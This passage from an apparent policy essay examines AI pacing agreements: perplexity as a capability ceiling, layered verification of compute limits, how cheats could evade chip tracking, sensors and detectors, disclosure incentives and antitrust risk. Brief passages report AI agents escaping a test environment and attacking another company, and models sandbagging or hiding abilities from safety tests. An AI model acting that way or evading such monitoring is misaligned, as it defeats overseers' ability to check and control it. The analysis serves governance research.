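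If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki doesn't know what these capabilities will be.

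He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One possibility is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters.

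An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A better training method shows up in a model's perplexity even if the company uses no extra hardware.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it misses progress made after pretraining. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. If the industry had set a ceiling at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could have kept to it and still made most of the same progress up to late 2025. This is the strongest evidence that a limit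 would shift effort to these other methods, because companies already know how to use them. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, which is presumably why he wants other measurements too.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. A common test set only partly solves this. Microsoft AI ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data and scored 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Microsoft had no reason to hide its model's ability, but under a binding ceiling a company would want a worse score. It could train on less of the kind of code in the test while improving its model at biology or persuasion, or it could submit a weaker model than its best. An evaluator would need to see the training records as well as the score.

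Other proposals would count how much AI research AI itself does. Thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that the safety organisation Apollo Research wants the government to get reports on this. Such reports would track the feared process more directly than perplexity does, but a cap based on them would be easy to evade. A company could keep a person nominally in charge of every experiment while that person approved whatever the AI suggested. Thezvi also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to keep AI under human control. The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, but thezvi says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

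### Who gains from a ceiling

Any limit also affects the ranking of the rivals. The Washington treaty fixed Japan's battleship tonnage at three fifths of the American or British total. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Sinha warns that requiring a certificate for each level of AI capability would likewise freeze the companies' ranking as it stood when the rule was adopted. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that regulation would burden new companies more than established ones such as Anthropic.

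A common perplexity ceiling would have nearly the opposite effect, at least among companies that can afford to reach it. If the ceiling were 0.70, the leaders would stop there while Microsoft and others caught up. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead over China, but a ceiling that China also observed would reduce that lead. In the Leuven model, a smaller lead can turn a race between two states that only the laggard wants into one that mutual assurance could stop. But if the agreement then collapsed, the rivals would be racing from nearly level positions, which Armstrong and colleagues found to be the most dangerous.

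## What can be verified about AI development

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. A rival can look for signs of them from outside by tracking chips from the factory, photographing the buildings that house them, estimating how much electricity those buildings use, and sometimes measuring how much data flows in and out. These methods don't directly show what the chips are computing.

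Suppose two governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical peak. A run at the limit therefore takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster would need about 45 megawatts.

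Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The run would use about 5 percent of that. If the whole site were filled with H100s working together perfectly, it could finish the run in a little over four days. A government that monitored only power use could easily miss a forbidden run inside a large data centre permitted to do other work.

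A secret data centre would be hard to find too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images could distinguish AI data centres from the tens of thousands of others, or always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They think a search for secret sites might work if the rules covered only very large ones, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. The run in the example needs fewer chips than that. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre.

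### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides the problem into four questions. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for months.

- Did the company use its chips in the way it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
- Did anyone use a known data centre for large-scale work that they didn't declare?
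- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large hidden collection of chips?

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching three kinds of violation but a 20 percent chance of catching the fourth, a well-informed cheat will choose the fourth, and the whole system will have only about a 20 percent chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions, so that the system could still work if one layer failed.

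The most direct layer uses security features in the AI chips. Many chips already have some form of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make each chip sign a record of the model, code and data it worked on, and count the records so that nobody could delete one unnoticed. This could catch false declarations and undeclared work, with the smallest margin of error of any layer. A cheat would try to evade it by finding a flaw in the chip's security or getting help from the company that designed or made the chip.

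Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that Intel had put through a demanding certification. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

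The next layer puts separate devices, called network taps, on the cables between servers. Each tap can copy only a random sample of the traffic, because a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Analysts then compare the sample with the work the company declared. A large training run should stand out because its chips constantly exchange data. A company could try to evade the taps by encrypting its traffic, sending some of it by another route, or keeping as much as possible inside each server. Taps on individual chips would miss less, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the connections.

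In 2025 nobody had worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster had run only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence about everything that enters and leaves a cluster. Someone would still have to check that evidence against the company's declaration and the rules. The method also does not detect hidden chips.

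Analog sensors, the third layer, measure physical quantities such as the chips' power draw. The verifier uses the measurements to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtracts the work that the company can prove it did for permitted purposes. To test that proof, the verifier repeats some of the work on computers it trusts. A company could cheat by disguising forbidden work as permitted work, or by exaggerating how much computing the permitted work required. For high precision, verifiers might need a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

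The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations in confidence, and governments can offer them rewards or asylum. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people, but only 18 percent with 20. Anyone cheating would therefore confine the work to a small group of loyal employees. A government might also watch its companies' staff and punish anyone who reported a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send employees on regular visits to a building that the verifier controls, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer.

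Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies in their answers. This might expose people who did not intend to report anything, but it would fail if they lied well or knew too little. National intelligence agencies, the sixth layer, can search for violations without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. They may be the best hope of finding a hidden site. But good counterintelligence could defeat them, and other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found.

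Governments could start using these personnel-based layers with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Funding has been small compared with the task. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure hardware to monitor AI chips, and an expected $2–10 million more announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware methods. They also warn that the personnel-based layers may weaken as AI takes over more research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

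### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart consider much the same methods but put more weight on what governments could do straight away. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre in person instead of relying on chips that report their own location.

| Question | What inspectors could do with access | Technology that would need less access | Development time, estimated in 2024 |
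|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Count them, check their serial numbers and install cameras | Chips that show roughly where they are by how fast they answer signals from known servers | 2–4 years |
| Are they training a large model? | Read the code running on them | A secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it | 2–5 years |
| Is the model in use the one that passed the tests? | Watch the company's researchers run the tests | Secure hardware that compares a digital fingerprint of the model at each stage | 1–4 years |

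Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version of the secure processor, reporting only location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Building the security into new AI chips would take longer, and those chips would then take more than a year to replace most of the existing stock.

One favoured proposal needs hardly any new technology. Inspectors would require a data centre to divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections would still let a pod answer users' questions, which mostly involves receiving and sending text, but they would hinder training a large model across pods, which involves constantly exchanging huge sets of numbers used to adjust the model.

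A pod that produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, needs to send 0.4 megabytes a second, so inspectors could set a limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, one full exchange of adjustments to a model of a trillion one-byte numbers would take more than eleven days, and training requires many thousands of exchanges. A pod working alone would need about 62 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading any code. But the limit would prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

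AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes an even stronger claim for simple methods. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. It compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a data centre that inspectors know about, but much less so for a hidden one.

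Inspectors who read the code could also learn some of a country's most valuable secrets, which is an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments worldwide want an agreement badly enough to accept this risk, with political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also admit that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code the chips are running.

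### Recognising work from its electric current

Scher and Thiergart also propose combining brief access with monitoring from outside. An inspector checks that a chip is doing permitted work and records a pattern of measurements, such as its power draw. The inspector can then leave, and sensors raise an alarm if the pattern changes too much. Because the comparison needs only a record of permitted work, the inspector doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise forbidden work.

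In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He fitted a statistical model to the current recorded while the chip was answering requests or idle. He then mixed in training and disguised it in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or changing its timing.

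The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, two other studies in 2026 reported accuracies of 97 and 98 percent with this approach, but against some disguises that the detectors hadn't learned, detection fell to 43 percent in one study and as low as 48 percent in the other. The latter restored detection to at least 98 percent by adding a test for each update to the model.

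Kimpson's detector has a serious weakness in the initial recording. To set the alarm threshold, he took 340 five-second stretches of permitted work, scored how unusual each one looked, and put the threshold at the level that only 5 percent of them exceeded. If an operator secretly added 18 stretches of model training, or 90 seconds, to the recording, training would make up 5 percent of it. The threshold would rise to the level of the training scores, and the detector would miss every stretch of one disguised training run without raising any alarm on permitted work. It would still flag undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would think it was working. The inspector therefore needs enough access to know exactly what the chip is doing during the recording.

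False alarms would also be a problem in a large data centre. If each of 40,000 chips set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 4,500 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips, but nobody has shown how well that works. The false alarm rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise.

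### Checking one data centre's claim

Suppose a company says that one of its data centres spent the past 90 days serving users and did not train a successor to its current model. The data centre has 40,000 chips like those in the first example, so it had 3.6 million chip-days over that period. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would have used about 80 percent of them.

The company first declares how many chips it has, which model they ran, and how much work they did. It also keeps records of users' requests and the model's answers, and gives the verifier a hash of each record, which is a short code computed from it. The verifier can't read the records from the hashes. Any change to a record would almost certainly change its hash, so the company can't rewrite its records unnoticed after it learns which ones the verifier wants to check.

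Inspectors then check the serial numbers of chips picked at random. If the company has secretly moved 5 percent of its chips to another site, checking 100 gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent. This check would reveal missing chips but not extra ones, so inspectors would also look for hidden rooms and use cameras to watch for chips going in or out.

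Next, the verifier picks a random sample of the records, favouring those that represent more computing time. It runs the declared model on the same requests on trusted hardware and compares the answers. Chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so both sides must agree beforehand how much variation to allow. Baker and colleagues think companies could control this variation with little overhead when a model is answering requests.

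If a forbidden run took up 80 percent of the computing time and the company invented records to cover it, three random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one invented record. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the data centre.

| Share of computing time covered by false records | Checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
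|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. But the company could keep genuine records and overstate how much computing the recorded work took. Suppose the verifier assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, and so calculates that the declared work fills all 90 days. If the company's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, the same work takes only 72 days. Every answer passes the check, and the company has 720,000 chip-days left for other work, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a quarter of the limit, so four such data centres could together complete a forbidden run.

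The verifier could guard against this by assuming 50 percent efficiency. But an honest company that achieved only 40 percent would then be unable to account for a fifth of its computing time, and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers help honest companies reach the assumed efficiency, and that they use measurements such as power draw to spot unexpected methods. The problem is hard because the share of a chip's peak speed that a company uses can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task and the software.

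With the sensors and pod limits described earlier, a company that passed the re-running test by overstating its computing would still have to make its training look like permitted work and coordinate thousands of chips over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart imagine a company combining several such methods until the computing time it can't account for is too little for a violation.

### Who has to trust the checking hardware?

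To have the work re-run, the company must hand over its model and its users' requests, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The company controls the room they are in, searches people as they leave, blocks wireless signals and limits what information leaves.

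A check that releases only a yes or a no reveals at most one bit. A thousand such checks would reveal at most a thousand bits, whereas the trillion-byte model in the earlier example takes up eight trillion. A verifier that chose its questions cleverly could still learn something sensitive, so the company would want to approve the questions or limit their scope. But the verifier may want to keep some test questions secret, because a company that knows them in advance can prepare its model to pass.

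Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, might let a company and a verifier run a check without revealing their secrets to each other. Each encrypts its data so that only one particular program, running on particular hardware, can open it. Both inspect the program beforehand, and the hardware then runs it and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In an agreement between rival states, however, both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, since a hidden flaw could leak the model or allow a false result. China and the United States would each have good reason to be wary of the other's chips. Designers of machines for checking warheads face the same problem.

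The two sides could build trust in simpler devices, such as network taps and sensors, by publishing the designs, watching the manufacturing and taking some of the finished devices apart. If 1 percent of the devices contained a hidden function, taking apart 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding one. This may be enough for a verifier worried about missing a large training run, because a cheat would probably have to rig many devices to hide it. A company worried about theft needs more protection, because a single rigged device might be enough to steal a model. It would want to keep every device off the internet and control the data that inspectors take away.

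The rivals also have to decide how much to reveal about the checks. Baker and colleagues see a case for opening some details to public testing and keeping others confidential, so that cheats can't prepare for everything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders, and that people could misuse the methods. A system that lets an international body watch every large data centre could also help a government watch or control its own companies. Baker and colleagues would limit this danger by exempting small computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware.

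### What inspectors could still miss

A complete record of declared chips' activity would not reveal undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Anyone who hid about 2 percent of that year's output would have enough chips for the run in the first example. Tracking chips from the factory would cover only new ones, so inspectors would have to find older chips through sales records, informants and reports from their owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a system in which cloud companies act as checkpoints, as banks do in financial regulation, but points out that developers who own their chips don't need a cloud company.

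*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether someone could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Those chips are so common that tracking them would intrude much more on ordinary life than tracking specialised ones.

A cheat could also split a training run among several small sites. Seven sites with about 4,600 chips each could do the work in the first example, and each would draw only about 6.5 megawatts. Exchanging data over long distances slows training, but developers are getting better at training this way. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would make an agreement much more expensive and intrusive.

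Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell which data centres are training a model. In this method, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. During the attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer users. Suppose the attempts take 90 percent of the computing, and the developer makes the adjustments at another site. The first site would be doing most of the computing for training, but it would pass every check that re-runs its declared model and compares the answers, because it is running that model.

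Inspectors would need to find out who had requested the answers and what the company did with them. The limit on a pod's communication might help by slowing the delivery of each updated model, but the company could send only small changes. Kimpson's test doesn't cover this case, because it counts a period of activity as training only if it includes at least one complete update to the model. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining, and say that an agreement may later have to cover other training and everyday use.

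Any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a developer who needed 32,000 chips for 90 days today would need about 10,700 next year, 3,600 the year after and 1,200 the year after that. Eventually the number would fall below the margin of error of any practical inspection. Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently stop a particular capability from spreading, but they think it could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build those systems. Scher and Thiergart add that a highly capable AI might find ways around checks designed to catch human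 cheats.

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not establish that a model is safe. Secure hardware could show that a company ran an agreed test on the same model it later released, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a mostly solved problem in principle. But the test may be inadequate, because its designers overlooked a danger or don't know how to bring out everything the model can do. The company could train the model to do badly on questions about dangerous skills, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities without being trained to. Some dangers may appear only after release, when the model interacts with other software and with users its testers didn't anticipate.

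## What AI companies tell one another and the public

No international agreement yet puts inspectors or sensors in AI companies' data centres, so rivals learn about each other largely from what each company chooses to publish. This includes safety policies, system cards (reports on a new model's abilities and how the company tested it), accounts of accidents, measurements of progress and warnings about attacks. A rival deciding whether to hold back wants to know what the other company can do, how it behaves and what it intends, and must also judge how far to believe what it reads.

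| Disclosure | What it mainly reveals | Can a rival rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Intention | Only until the company changes the policy |
| System card | Capability and some conduct | Partly: outsiders can test a released model, but can't see which tests the company left out |
| Incident report | Conduct | Mostly for what it admits, but not for completeness |
| Progress metric | Capability | Only if the rival can repeat the measurement |
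| Security warning | A danger that others may share | Usually, because the rival can look for the same flaw in its own systems |

Statements of intention are the weakest evidence, and a company may qualify them elsewhere. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote in its investor prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival should give the prospectus more weight than Amodei's essay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

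Incident reports are more believable because they embarrass the company. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to invent the story, but it also couldn't have kept the attack quiet for long, because the victim was another company. Outsiders don't see an accident that stays inside a company, so a company's silence offers little reassurance. If 60 percent of companies had a serious internal accident in a given year and 30 percent of those published it, a company that published nothing would still have a 51 percent chance of having had one.

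### How much companies disclose voluntarily

In 2019, Askell and colleagues recommended that AI companies open more of their work to oversight. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, so the market does little to reward careful companies. Disclosure can increase trust, but a company that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage because its rivals learn from it and share nothing in return.

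*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) focuses on how outsiders could check what companies say. It urges developers to make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, outsiders could check the claim "we ran this test on this model before release", but not "we take safety seriously". The paper's ten proposals include outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, secure hardware and a shared system for reporting incidents. It notes that companies seldom share incidents because a company that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

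Five years later, companies still disclosed much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Each company could earn up to 100 points, one for each item it disclosed about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would have been about 35.

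The drop of 18 points overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. The results by topic are more informative than the average. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the compute they used for training, and what happens after a model is released. A rival trying to work out how fast a company is moving would most want the figures on data and compute.

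AI companies share some information with one another in private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make AI models unsafe or insecure, threats from attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is the easiest kind of information to share because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can help every member and gives away little about the sender's plans. The announcement listed the categories but didn't include the text of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

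The five members that the transparency index scored came out in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead.

### What OpenAI's progress data told its rivals

OpenAI's release of perplexity scores in November 2026 was unusual because it showed rivals how quickly the company's models were improving. OpenAI admitted that the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. It reported a steep acceleration in 2026, which it attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also said AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

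Most rivals can't check these numbers, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. OpenAI also has some incentive to look strong, since investors and recruits see the same graph. Microsoft is an exception, because it tested its own model on OpenAI's data. Both companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way, and Microsoft's model scored close to the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about close races, learning that the scores are close could make both companies less careful.

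Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the log-perplexity by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and then by the average number of bytes in a token. If two models both have a log-perplexity of 0.80, but the first model's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 3.2, they score 0.29 and 0.36 bits per byte, so the first is the better predictor. Companies would still need a common set of test data that none of them had trained on. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that floor, small improvements in the score could hide large gains in ability.

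Other doubts concern what the scores mean. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The AI researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Once several companies disclose a number, the others come under pressure to follow, because silence usually looks like an admission of a poor score. But Anthropic had a reason to stay silent whatever its score. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, and if it published a number that its prospectus had left out, shareholders might sue over the omission. Rivals therefore couldn't infer much from its silence.

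### What the law makes companies disclose

Governments have begun to require some disclosures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and evidence from disclosure could help governments write more precise rules later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough that transparency is no longer enough.

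| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
| What the government sees | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; serious incidents, if the model poses a systemic risk |
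| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The law, SB 53, also forbids these companies to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. This makes a published policy more reliable evidence of conduct, though a company may still revise its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

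Rivals see only what the public sees, and companies may black out trade secrets. Incident reports go to officials in confidence, and California plans to publish only anonymous annual summaries. So a company can't use these laws to confirm that a particular rival is behaving well, and has to trust the government to notice and act on problems. The American fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while 3% of its revenue would be $600 million.

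Requiring all companies to disclose changes their incentives, because it removes the disadvantage of disclosing alone. Lawfare gives the example of training practices, which companies have no clear business interest in revealing, even though the information is probably essential for governing AI well.

Suppose two companies have each had a serious accident. A company that reports its accident spends 1 on staff time and legal fees, and loses customers worth another 2 to its rival if the rival stays silent. Each company gains 2 from learning about the other's accident.

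| | Rival reports | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Report** | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
| **Stay silent** | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

The companies' choice between reporting accidents and concealing them is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's payoff is 3 higher if it stays silent, whatever its rival does, so neither reports and both get 0. If a law imposes an expected penalty above 3 for silence, both report and each gets 1. Neither loses customers, because neither looks worse than the other. If the regulator discovers only half of concealed accidents, the fine must be above 6.

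The benefit depends on the companies learning from each other. If the reports stay in a regulator's files, each company loses 1 from the duty to report and neither gains the 2. Rivals would still learn something when a company published no accidents. In the earlier example, if a law raised the share of accidents that companies publish from 30 to 90 percent, the chance that a silent company had had an accident would fall from 51 to 13 percent.

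### When openness helps the sellers

Rivals who can see each other's conduct may also use that knowledge against their customers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Buyers had been negotiating confidential discounts, and the authority hoped publishing the prices would make the firms compete harder. Within a year, average prices rose 15 to 20 percent, while general inflation was about 2 percent or less.

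Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise in prices. They concluded that publishing prices had allowed the firms to compete less. A firm that secretly undercut its rivals had been hard to catch, but now they could see the lower price and match it. A discount therefore no longer won much business, and the firms could keep prices up without meeting or signing an agreement.

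This is only one case, and such restraint is easiest to keep up in an industry like concrete, with a standard product and few local sellers. But it shows that transparency can support restraint whether or not the restraint benefits anyone else. AI companies that publish their progress could hold back to finish safety work, or because slower improvement is cheaper and more profitable. Customers would get worse models in both cases. The argument for allowing companies to hold back for safety is that it can protect people from a dangerous model, including people who never bought anything from the company, whereas high concrete prices protect nobody.

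Under guidance withdrawn in 2023, American competition agencies would normally leave an exchange of health care price data alone if an outsider collected the data, at least five firms contributed, the figures were more than three months old, and nobody could identify any one firm's numbers. Monitoring an AI agreement requires nearly the opposite, because rivals need recent figures that name each company.

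### Sharing hazards and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors simply to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warn that a court could condemn an agreement to slow AI development in the same way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. They think a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable.

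AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in 1978. An engineers' society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

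Sharing information about hazards is much safer legally than agreeing on pace, capabilities or release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law. If one AI company tells the others about a new way to trick models into helping with a biological weapon, they can all fix the flaw and still decide for themselves when to release their models. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates are legal.

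Shared safety tests fall somewhere in between. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Companies have had little official guidance on such cases since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies had not replaced them by July 2026.

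Even public statements carry some legal risk. A company that announces its own restraint and invites rivals to respond, as Osgood recommended, may be making what a competition lawyer would call an offer to collude. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told investment analysts on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC acted even though the rival hadn't accepted.

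On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

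These are allegations, and American courts don't infer an agreement from similar behaviour by competitors alone. But the plaintiffs could collect three times their losses if they won, so the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the public signals that would help rivals trust each other.

### The waiver and the cartel objection

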